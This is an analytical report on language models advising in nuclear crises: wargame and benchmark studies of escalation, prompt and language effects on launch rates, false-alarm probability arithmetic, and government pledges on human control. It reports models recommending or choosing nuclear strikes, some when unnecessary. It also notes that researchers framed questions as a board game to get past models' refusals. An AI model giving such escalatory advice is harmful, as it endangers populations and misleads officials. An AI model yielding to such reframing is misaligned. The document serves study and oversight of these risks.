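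Using or threatening nuclear weapons rarely made a rival back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents this figure as the response to nuclear use, but it also covers announcements and deployments. For moves at 450 or above, the figure is 18 per cent in the paper's main text and 14 per cent in an appendix. In these games, then, a leader who followed advice to strike in order to make the enemy retreat would have failed more than four times out of five.

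The wording of such advice could make it hard to resist. In the game where an accident led to all-out war, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as "controlled" and confined to military targets. A lawyer checking the target list would have found this description accurate. But the plan also dangerously assumed that nothing would go wrong and that the enemy would see the strikes as limited too. Even a careful review of the targets would not have helped if nobody questioned those assumptions.

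### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Two earlier studies warned of escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five models of that period, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations that could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones and nuclear use was rare.

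*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national-security experts in a fictional US–China crisis that offered no nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's decisions. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Human vs. Machine* concludes more mildly that they can be more aggressive and that changes to the scenario affect them a lot.

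The later studies also find that results depend heavily on the set-up, but they disagree about how often models choose nuclear escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a named state should do in 76 crises, with five possible answers ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, also Chinese. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

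This figure is not directly comparable with Payne's 95 per cent, because Payne counts games and the benchmark counts single answers. His models made about 650 moves. At least 28 of these, or 4 per cent, were at 450 or above, and the share would be about 11 per cent even if both sides had ended every game with such a move. An average game had about 31 moves, so a small risk per move can add up. If a model recommended nuclear use 1.9 per cent of the time and each answer were independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation in 31 requests would be 1 − 0.981³¹, or about 45 per cent. This is only an illustration, since answers within one crisis would not be independent, but it suggests that a low rate on single questions is not very reassuring if a government consults a model throughout a crisis.

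Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An aide who asked once could not tell whether the recommendation was firm or nearly random. Asking again is therefore an easy and useful way to test a recommendation, but it doesn't verify it, since every answer comes from the same model.

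Seven of the eight models also recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the rest of the scenario was the same. This could be a reasonable view of a weak state with few alternatives, or it could come from the way people write about North Korea. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Do the rules of the game produce the escalation?

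Payne's rules reward the side that escalates further. After each turn, the state that chose the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead wins the game. A threat against cities counts as no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side has used a tactical weapon, so using one makes later threats more valuable. The rule for mutual destruction applies only if both sides choose all-out war in the same turn. The models were not given the numbers in these rules, but they received the results of earlier turns and could learn from them. A concession normally loses territory under these rules, which may be the main reason no model made one.

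But the rules can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-5.2 played itself under the same rules in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond the first nuclear signal in 40 turns. Claude and Gemini threatened cities in the same scenario within 16 turns.

Dustin League and William Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that an AI player's goal matters most in determining whether it escalates. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they describe a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war in a version that gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and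 Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they present their explanation as a hypothesis. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead attribute escalation to the models' training text, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by Rian Touchent, shows how much a prompt can influence a model's advice. Nine models advised a state called Alpha in the final round of a board game. Alpha had nuclear weapons, its opponent Beta had none, and a launch guaranteed victory. In the prompt, Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians. The table gives the English-language results for four of the models, with 30 runs per figure.

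| Model | Launches when Alpha was losing (%) | Launches when level (%) | Launches when Alpha was winning anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of Payne's three models when there was no deadline, but in this game it launched every time, even when it did not need to. A model that is cautious in one game may therefore not be cautious in another.

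Even wording unrelated to strategy affected launch rates. When Alpha was winning anyway, Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent in English to zero in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to analyse in Japanese produced 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so using Japanese isn't a general safeguard.

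This is a good reason not to describe models as simply bloodthirsty, but their advice still calls for caution because real users also write prompts. A government in a crisis would have an objective, would often face a deadline, and would probably tell the model about both. If League and Dawson are right, a model becomes more dangerous under those conditions. Whether the danger comes from the prompt or the training still matters for the remedy, since staff can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon but can't change what a company trained its model on.

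League and Dawson call for a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only the goals and whether players choose moves from a menu. They warn that repetition alone can't reveal a bias that every run shares.

### Nothing at stake, and no authority to launch

Another objection is that a model loses nothing when it destroys an imaginary city. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thinks models may not understand stakes as people do (quoted from *New Scientist* in Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*, 2026). The lack of real stakes makes a game less realistic for human players, who would be frightened in a real crisis, but it makes little difference for a model, which would have nothing to lose in a real crisis either.

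Calling the scenario a game may still change a model's answers. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. They might also refuse to answer a president, which would probably be safe. But Jensen and colleagues asked about real states and got very few refusals, so refusals can't be relied on.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract scenarios give only limited insight into real escalation, and describes giving a model military doctrine, past cases and lessons from human wargames instead. This should make the model's advice more relevant, but it also gives the model more past decisions that it could repeat. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the AI player running France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model could make the same kind of mistake in a nuclear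 crisis that looks like an old one but differs in an important detail.

No state is publicly known to use a language model to decide on a launch, and Payne writes that nobody proposes this. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the decision to launch must stay with the president. But he also thinks that AI has to be used throughout the rest of the nuclear command system, particularly in warning and detection. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but urges the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate.

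Some of this advice already exists outside government. Researchers at the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, used GPT-5.1 to simulate conflicts with China under different nuclear postures, including one in which the United States uses nuclear weapons first. A policymaker who relied on such results might buy different weapons or write a different war plan years before any crisis. This route to escalation is slow and leaves people plenty of time to question the simulation. But by the time a crisis comes, the model's assumptions may be part of a war plan, and everyone may have forgotten that a model helped write it.

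### Would anyone follow the advice?

Researchers do not seem to have published a controlled experiment that measures whether experienced officials follow a language model's advice during a simulated nuclear crisis. The danger depends on this, because a model's tendency to escalate hardly matters if leaders ignore its advice. If they nearly always follow it, studies of the model's behaviour are in effect studies of what a government would do. Computer Weekly points out that Payne did not test how people respond to AI advice. Jensen and colleagues did not test this either, nor did Touchent.

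A few exercises come close to testing how people use an AI adviser in a nuclear crisis. The European Leadership Network (2026), a think tank, held a workshop in which young professionals, including military advisers, tried a prototype nuclear-crisis simulation with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* put players with at least ten years of national-security experience in a crisis between nuclear powers, but it varied what they knew and did not give them an AI adviser's recommendations.

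*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared advice from an AI version of the US National Security Council with advice from a human council in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The AI council produced long lists that tried to cover almost every angle, including evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communications, while the human council concentrated on a few large decisions. A long list may remind a leader of something the staff forgot, but it takes longer to read and question, and its thoroughness may make each item look better considered than it was.

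The experiments on wrong target advice can't fill the gap, because their participants were identifying aircraft or buildings, while a leader weighing a nuclear strike has to judge what another government will do. The cadets who spent three months with a robot adviser faced a choice more like a leader's, but they weren't playing against an enemy who could respond.

Either result is plausible. A president has many human advisers who would object to a nuclear strike, and people who distrust a targeting tool when civilians might die would presumably distrust a model that recommended using nuclear weapons. They seem more likely to accept a model's advice to take a smaller step, such as raising the alert level, or its forecast that the enemy is bluffing. A tired staff might also pass on that kind of advice without mentioning that it came from a model.

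A proper test would not be very hard to build. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for experimental wargames on AI decision support, and notes that Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in nuclear devastation, contributed to a change in US policy. Researchers could give teams of officials the same crisis, record what each team intended to do, and then show it a recommendation, chosen at random, to escalate or to wait. In some games, the recommendation should rest on a false report that the team could expose with one phone call. This would show how often teams changed their plans and how often they phoned to check the report.

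## How much a human check changes the chance of acting on a false alarm

The danger of a warning system depends on how often officials accept a false report, how many false reports reach them, and how rare real attacks are. Researchers therefore could not judge the danger from the acceptance rate alone, even if they measured it exactly. The worked examples use simple arithmetic to show how the three factors combine. Their inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real warning system.

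### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a system repeatedly assesses its sensor data, and a real attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 assessments. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 assessments. Despite these low error rates, an alert from this system would probably be false.

In 10 million assessments, there would be 100 real attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 assessments would produce about 1,000 false alarms. An officer who received one of these 1,099 alerts and knew nothing else should put the chance of a real attack at 99 in 1,099, or about 9 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

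P(attack, given an alert) = (0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

Dual phenomenology is so valuable because a second sensor can greatly change the chance that an alert is real. If the second sensor is just as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about one in 10,000 of the false alarms. The chance that a confirmed alert is real therefore rises from 9 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If the second sensor should have detected the missiles by then and hasn't, the chance that the alert is real falls to about 0.1 per cent.

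The answer also depends heavily on the starting probability, or prior. If officers in a crisis think an attack is 100 times more likely than usual, the same single alert implies a 91 per cent chance of a real attack. The evidence from the sensor is the same, so the whole difference comes from a prior that somebody had to guess.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high. At the assumed prior, a system that made 100,000 of these assessments a year would face one real attack a year, which is far more than is realistic. For any system that assesses its data that often, the true prior must be far lower, and so must the share of alerts that are real.

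### Fewer alerts, but more trust in each one

A human check is supposed to stop false alarms before anyone acts on them. If N false alarms reach a person each year, and the person accepts each one as real with probability a, the expected number of accepted false alarms per year is N × a.

Suppose new software cuts false alerts from ten a year to one. The officer comes to trust the system more, and the chance of accepting a false alert rises from 1 per cent to 20 per cent.

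| Situation | False alerts a year (N) | Chance of acceptance (a) | Accepted false alarms a year (N × a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, no human check | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Old system, human check | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| New system, same acceptance | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| New system, break-even | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| New system, more trust | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |

The new system produces a tenth as many false alerts, but the number of accepted false alarms doubles, from one every ten years to one every five. The improvement disappears once the officer's acceptance rate has risen by the same factor as false alerts have fallen, in this case tenfold. The officer's check is still useful at a 20 per cent acceptance rate, since without it every false alert would go through.

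The acceptance rates from the experiments on aircraft and drone strikes should not go into this formula, because the participants were not handling missile warnings.

The acceptance rate can also rise without anyone becoming more trusting, because software may remove mainly the alerts that people would have dismissed anyway. Suppose nine of the ten yearly alerts are obvious mistakes, which the officer accepts 0.1 per cent of the time, and the tenth is convincing, with a 9.1 per cent chance of acceptance. The average is 1 per cent, as before. If the software removes the nine obvious mistakes, the average rises to 9.1 per cent, while accepted false alarms fall only from 0.1 to 0.091 a year. A 90 per cent cut in alerts has therefore reduced the danger by only 9 per cent.

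### What a second checker adds

Two checkers who each accept 1 per cent of false alerts would both accept only 0.01 per cent of them, or one in 10,000, if their judgements were independent. Suppose instead that in 10 per cent of cases the second checker simply repeats the first one's answer. The joint rate is then:

(0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 0.01%) = 0.109%

That is about eleven times higher. Training the second checker would barely help. Even if the second checker never accepted a false alert when thinking independently, the joint rate would still be 0.1 per cent, all of it from repeated answers. Repetition in 1 per cent of cases is enough to double the joint rate.

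Checkers can make the same mistake without talking to each other. If two officers in separate rooms receive the mixture of nine obvious mistakes and one convincing alert, about 0.083 per cent of false alerts will be accepted by both, eight times the figure if their errors were fully independent. Both officers believe the convincing alert for the same reason. Giving one of them data from a different sensor might solve this, but putting them in separate buildings would not.

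Analysts should therefore multiply the first checker's rate by the chance that the second accepts an alert the first has already accepted. They should multiply the two individual rates only if they have grounds to think the judgements are independent. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), written for the US government, recommends such conditional probabilities for events that depend on one another.

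How well these safeguards work also depends on the country. In January 2018, the authorities in Hawaii mistakenly announced a North Korean missile attack. An earlier volume of the same study, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), explains why the US government did not overreact. Other sensors detected no attack, warning officers immediately admitted the mistake, and officials thought a North Korean attack on Hawaii unlikely. All three safeguards would have been weaker in North Korea. Its warning system relies on radar and has less redundancy, an officer who admitted a mistake might face worse than dismissal, and its leaders had more reason to expect an attack after President Trump's recent statements.

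### The price of scepticism

A checker who rejects more false alerts usually rejects more true warnings too. Suppose each of two independent checkers accepts 1 per cent of false alerts and rejects 5 per cent of true warnings.

| Rule | False alerts accepted | True warnings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 1% | 5% |
| Both must accept | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Either can accept | 1.99% | 0.25% |

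Requiring agreement almost eliminates accepted false alerts but nearly doubles the share of true warnings rejected. Governments may be tempted to make the opposite tradeoff as they become more afraid. The National Academies describe a model by the American strategist Thomas Schelling in which a state that increasingly fears a surprise attack switches on extra warning systems that may be less reliable. This makes the state less likely to miss an attack but more likely to receive a false warning.

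How sure a leader should be before launching depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If launching on a false alarm is 99 times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, a leader should launch only when the chance of a real attack exceeds 99 per cent. A single alert with a 9 per cent chance of being real is far below that threshold. Launching would not stop the incoming missiles, so the main loss from waiting would be the weapons those missiles destroy.

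### Estimates of nuclear war by false alarm

A few researchers have tried to use real numbers in calculations like these. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how likely the United States or Russia is to launch missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. The paper calls this "inadvertent" war, though the order to launch would be deliberate.

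Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. They assumed that false alarms occur at random at a steady average rate, and that Russian systems work much like American ones. They then calculated the result 10,000 times by computer, drawing each input from a range. The inputs include the following, some of which come from their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013).

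| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | US records, 1977–83 |
| US–Russian crises | 0 to 0.06 a year, most likely 0.02 | The Cuban missile crisis and a few lesser alerts |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a leader launches in calm times | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One case, in 1995 |
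| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

A June 2013 preprint by Barrett and colleagues gave a median estimate of 0.9 per cent a year and a mean of 2 per cent. The 90 per cent range was 0.02 to 7 per cent, or about once in 5,000 years to once in 14. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the range became 0.001 to 5 per cent. The published version differs in many details.

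The model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for estimating the total risk. It assumes that the time officers need to resolve an ambiguous alert varies randomly, with an average of about 3.5 minutes. If they have w minutes before a leader must decide, the chance that they run out of time is e^(−w/3.5). With the appendix's central figures for a crisis, American leaders have about 20 minutes if the missiles seem to come from Russian territory, and the alert remains unresolved only 0.3 per cent of the time. If the missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine, leaders have just over three minutes, and the figure is about 40 per cent. How well the same officers can guard against a false alarm therefore depends heavily on the time available. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate of the chance of war would drop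 from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year.

Verification uses up some of this time. In the model, waiting for both satellites and radar takes about five minutes longer than acting on one of them. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries wait for both kinds of sensor in calm times, but that one kind is enough in a crisis.

They base this partly on Bruce Blair's account of American procedure. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence about the likelihood of war, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. High tension and one faulty sensor could therefore have produced that confidence. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

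Tension is a legitimate reason to raise the prior probability of an attack, but probably not by enough to match the evidence from a second sensor. In the earlier example, it would have to raise the prior from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 11. Even in a week of severe crisis, nobody should expect one assessment in 11 to coincide with a real attack.

### How far to trust the estimates

Barrett and colleagues checked their results against history. The 37 years from 1975 to 2012 passed without a war of this kind, which is enough to reject an annual risk above about 8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This is a weak test, because 37 years without such a war would be likely whether the annual risk were 0.9 per cent (about a 72 per cent chance) or 0.02 per cent (over 99 per cent).

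Martin Hellman, an American cryptographer who has written on nuclear risk, had earlier estimated that deterrence fails at a rate of roughly 1 per cent a year. His figure is similar to Barrett and colleagues' but covers every route to nuclear war between the two countries, while theirs covers only false alarms and nuclear terrorism mistaken for an attack. The two estimates are also not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their figures for the frequency of crises from Hellman.

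The inputs have weaknesses, most of which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. The American alarm records were already 30 years old when they used them, and NORAD has released no comparable figures since the mid-1980s. Cold War crises may be a poor guide to later ones. Some of the chosen ranges probably make the estimated risk too high, but the model also leaves out many ways a war could start, which makes the estimate too low. It is unclear which effect is larger.

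Later writers have raised broader doubts about the method. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks it is promising but sees serious difficulties in transferring it from nuclear power and spaceflight to deterrence. Nobody can test a president's decisions thousands of times, as engineers can test a valve. The National Academies say the main challenges include identifying the scenarios and assessing their probabilities. Scouras, in *Reflections*, concludes that this method, case studies, expert judgement and complex-systems theory are each insufficient alone. When Baum and Barrett returned to the subject with de Neufville in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), they published a more detailed model but no overall probability, explaining that a number would have required more analysis than one paper could provide.

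When Barrett and colleagues lowered the rate of false alarms in their 2013 model, the risk of war fell by a smaller proportion. With fewer past alarms, the model has fewer examples of alarms that stopped before reaching the president, so its formula assigns a higher probability to the next one getting that far. The result doesn't show that people trust rarer alerts more, though it could easily be read that way.

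### From an accepted alarm to a launch

The annual chance of a mistaken launch is much lower than N × a. It is roughly N × a multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that the earlier steps have happened. The warning must reach a leader, the leader must believe it and decide not to wait, and military staff must carry out the order.

The leader's decision is the hardest of these to estimate. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led an American or Russian leader to consider immediate nuclear retaliation. In 1995, Russian warning systems detected a scientific rocket from Norway that looked like it might be a submarine-launched Trident missile, and Russia's leaders decided not to retaliate.

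Given one case with no launch, a standard statistical formula gives an average launch probability of one third. A second such case would reduce it to one quarter. There are no cases from a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. These figures are a fair way to express ignorance, but they are not findings about how leaders behave.

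The estimated risk depends heavily on how often leaders would launch in response to a false alarm. Suppose officers accept 0.1 false alarms a year and one in ten of those reaches a leader. If leaders launch one third of the time, a mistaken launch happens about once in 300 years. If they launch 1 per cent of the time, it happens once in 10,000 years. Better data on officers would not narrow this gap. Exercises reveal only a little about what leaders would do, because a leader who knows that the missiles are imaginary may decide differently when they seem real. Governments may also keep their launch policies vague to complicate an enemy's plans.

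Analysts can still compare warning systems without knowing the final probability. If everything after the officer's decision stays the same, halving N × a halves the risk of a mistaken launch. But a leader who hears that the new system almost never raises a false alarm may believe its alarms more readily too, and the later probabilities would then rise along with a.

### Could AI lower the total risk?

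Software that combines sensors might reject many false alarms, and unlike human operators, it does not get tired on a night shift. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has already improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz argues that many warnings about AI assume armed forces will behave foolishly. He thinks militaries test their systems strictly and want to keep control of their most destructive weapons.

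Horowitz also sees dangers. Developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, an enemy might feed it false data, and a government that trusted it completely might cut the number of watch officers. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about the right amount. In missile warning, slightly too little trust might be useful as a hedge against automation bias. He concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely.

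To reduce the risk from false missile warnings, AI would have to remove false alerts that people might have believed, since removing only the obvious mistakes achieves little. If officers accept more of the remaining alerts, or leaders believe them more readily, the combined increase must be too small to cancel out the drop in the number of alerts. The software must not discard many real warnings, and it must leave officers a second source to consult rather than only a merged score. People would also have to spend any time gained from faster detection on checking.

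The first four of these conditions seem achievable in calm times, when engineers can compare the software's output with a steady supply of harmless events. They are much harder to meet in a crisis. Crises account for about half of the total risk in Barrett and colleagues' main estimates, but if a three-week crisis occurs once in 50 years, the two countries are in crisis only about 0.1 per cent of the time. A filter could therefore work perfectly for decades without anyone learning how it performs when forces are on alert, sensors are under attack or an enemy is trying to deceive it.

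A reduction in accepted false alarms in early warning could be offset elsewhere, because N × a also applies to false target reports. Suppose analysts produce 100 target reports, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and AI helps them produce 1,000, of which 5 per cent are wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong reports has risen from 10 to 50. To keep the number of accepted mistakes the same, reviewers would have to accept wrong reports at one fifth of the previous rate, probably with far less time for each report.

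## Commitments to human control, and what would make checking possible

To catch a mistake in a machine's warnings or target reports, a reviewer needs evidence independent of the machine, enough time to consult it, the authority to reject the machine's output, and a record of where the information came from. Since 2022, governments have made a series of promises about human control over nuclear weapons and military AI. Most concern who makes the decision, and very few cover the information that person will have.

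### Who decides, and who informs the decision

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three countries promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, using the phrase "human in the loop".

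The statement China and the United States made in November 2024 is narrower. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes their promise to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement, but he considered it a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting.

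Suppose software classifies a satellite reading as an attack and sends the result straight to the president, who orders a launch. This would comply with the US–China statement, because a human made the decision, but it would break the 2022 promise, because no human took part in informing the president. A government could easily keep the 2022 promise without testing warnings before they reach the president. It could place an officer between the software and the president, with one screen, no second sensor and orders to pass on every warning within a minute.

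The phrase "in the loop" can be read more strictly. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, cites a description of what the phrase has meant in practice, which includes having a person "verify and analyze the information" that the command system provides. No government wrote that into its promise, and Klare and Liang criticise the lack of detail about how nuclear powers would implement it.

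The American sentence may be so vague because of how it came about. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he suggested such a commitment in mid-2021 and that Department of Defense officials found the idea weird. It got into the review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". If few people argued over the wording, few probably worked out what it would require of a warning officer.

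In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists include validating communications from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Validation here means confirming that an order really comes from the president, so it does not guard against a genuine order from a president who has received a false warning.

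India made a promise of the narrower kind in October 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) quotes India's UN representative as saying that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The NPT's members have not agreed on any common text. Their 2022 conference and the next one, in May 2026, both ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

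### Rules for weapons and military AI

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires that trained operators can understand a weapon's interface, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. These additional requirements are useful, but they concern the weapon, so an operator could meet all of them while relying on a target description that is ten years out of date.

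The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles that the United States launched in 2023, also covers decision-support software. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. They undertake to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, and to let their own defence staff audit the system's methods, data sources and documentation. These commitments address the problem more directly than any of the nuclear pledges, though the training would not have given the Patriot crews of 2003 a second source to consult.

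The Arms Control Association says the declaration recommends a human in the loop for all nuclear decisions. That matches the February 2023 draft, but the version that countries have endorsed since November 2023 has no nuclear clause.

In Geneva, government experts have been discussing rules for lethal autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons. Paragraph 39(c) of their August 2026 draft dealt partly with the origin of information. ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the paragraph as imposing "requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" on how the weapons operate. The group's final report, adopted on 4 September, mentions none of these four qualities, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch names Russia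 and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The final report keeps the principle that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

Losing traceability could matter in a crisis between nuclear powers, because a state that cannot reconstruct why its autonomous weapon hit the wrong ship will struggle to show that the attack was an accident. But the August draft would not have covered a system like Maven, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

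A review conference in November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The Red Cross committee regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding treaty. It urged states to act on an October resolution in which 163 of them had called for negotiating an instrument.

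### The General Assembly's demand

In resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, which covers much more than the launch decision. The preamble mentions hallucinations, misleading outputs and shortened response times. It also mentions automation bias, but treats it as something that affects training data and algorithm design, when the bias is in the people who use the systems. The resolution contains no specific requirement to address any of these concerns.

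The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against a text that quotes their own promises. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that no nuclear weapon state voted in favour, but argues that the resolution has created a platform for further talks.

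General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. A year later, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The table applies the four questions to each text. "No" means that it contains no explicit requirement.

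| Commitment | Independent source? | Enough time? | Authority to reject the output? | Record of origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | No | No | Implied | No |
| US–China statement, 2024 | No | No | For the launch decision | No |
| US defence authorization act for 2025 | No | No | For the launch decision | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | No | No | For the use of force | Partly |
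| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| UN experts' report on autonomous weapons, 2026 | None reported | None reported | In general terms | Traceability removed |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | No | No | In general terms | No |

"Partly" in the last column refers to rules that make a system's data sources and design open to audit. An audit would help an engineer find out how the developers built a targeting tool, but it would not necessarily tell a commander that the evidence for a particular building dates from 2013.

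Governments most readily promise that people will have authority over the use of force, but people already had that authority in several of the worst cases. The commanders who approved the Minab target could have refused, and the captain of the Vincennes could have chosen not to turn his launch key. With better information, they might have decided differently.

### The case for moving faster

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the US military's use of AI. He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. One of the strategy's main projects is to develop AI agents that support decisions from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Hegseth openly accepted that some of these systems would be imperfect, but he judged moving too slowly to be the greater risk.

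Supporters of this approach argue that delay also kills people, for example when an enemy launcher fires on soldiers because analysts needed another hour to find it. They also argue that a rival with faster targeting could win a war before a slower military had organised its defence, and might be more willing to start one. Using new software in the field reveals faults that years of laboratory testing could miss. And if people go through a period of trusting a new technology too little, as Horowitz expects, a military that holds back during that period is choosing the less reliable option.

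McGuire would keep AI out of only one part of nuclear command, the launch decision, and calls the broader slogan of "no AI" "profoundly wrong". Klare and Liang disagree with McGuire about early warning, where they think it is premature to rely on algorithms even for recognising patterns in the data. An algorithm trained on simulated attacks might learn signs of attack that appear only in the simulations, or mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

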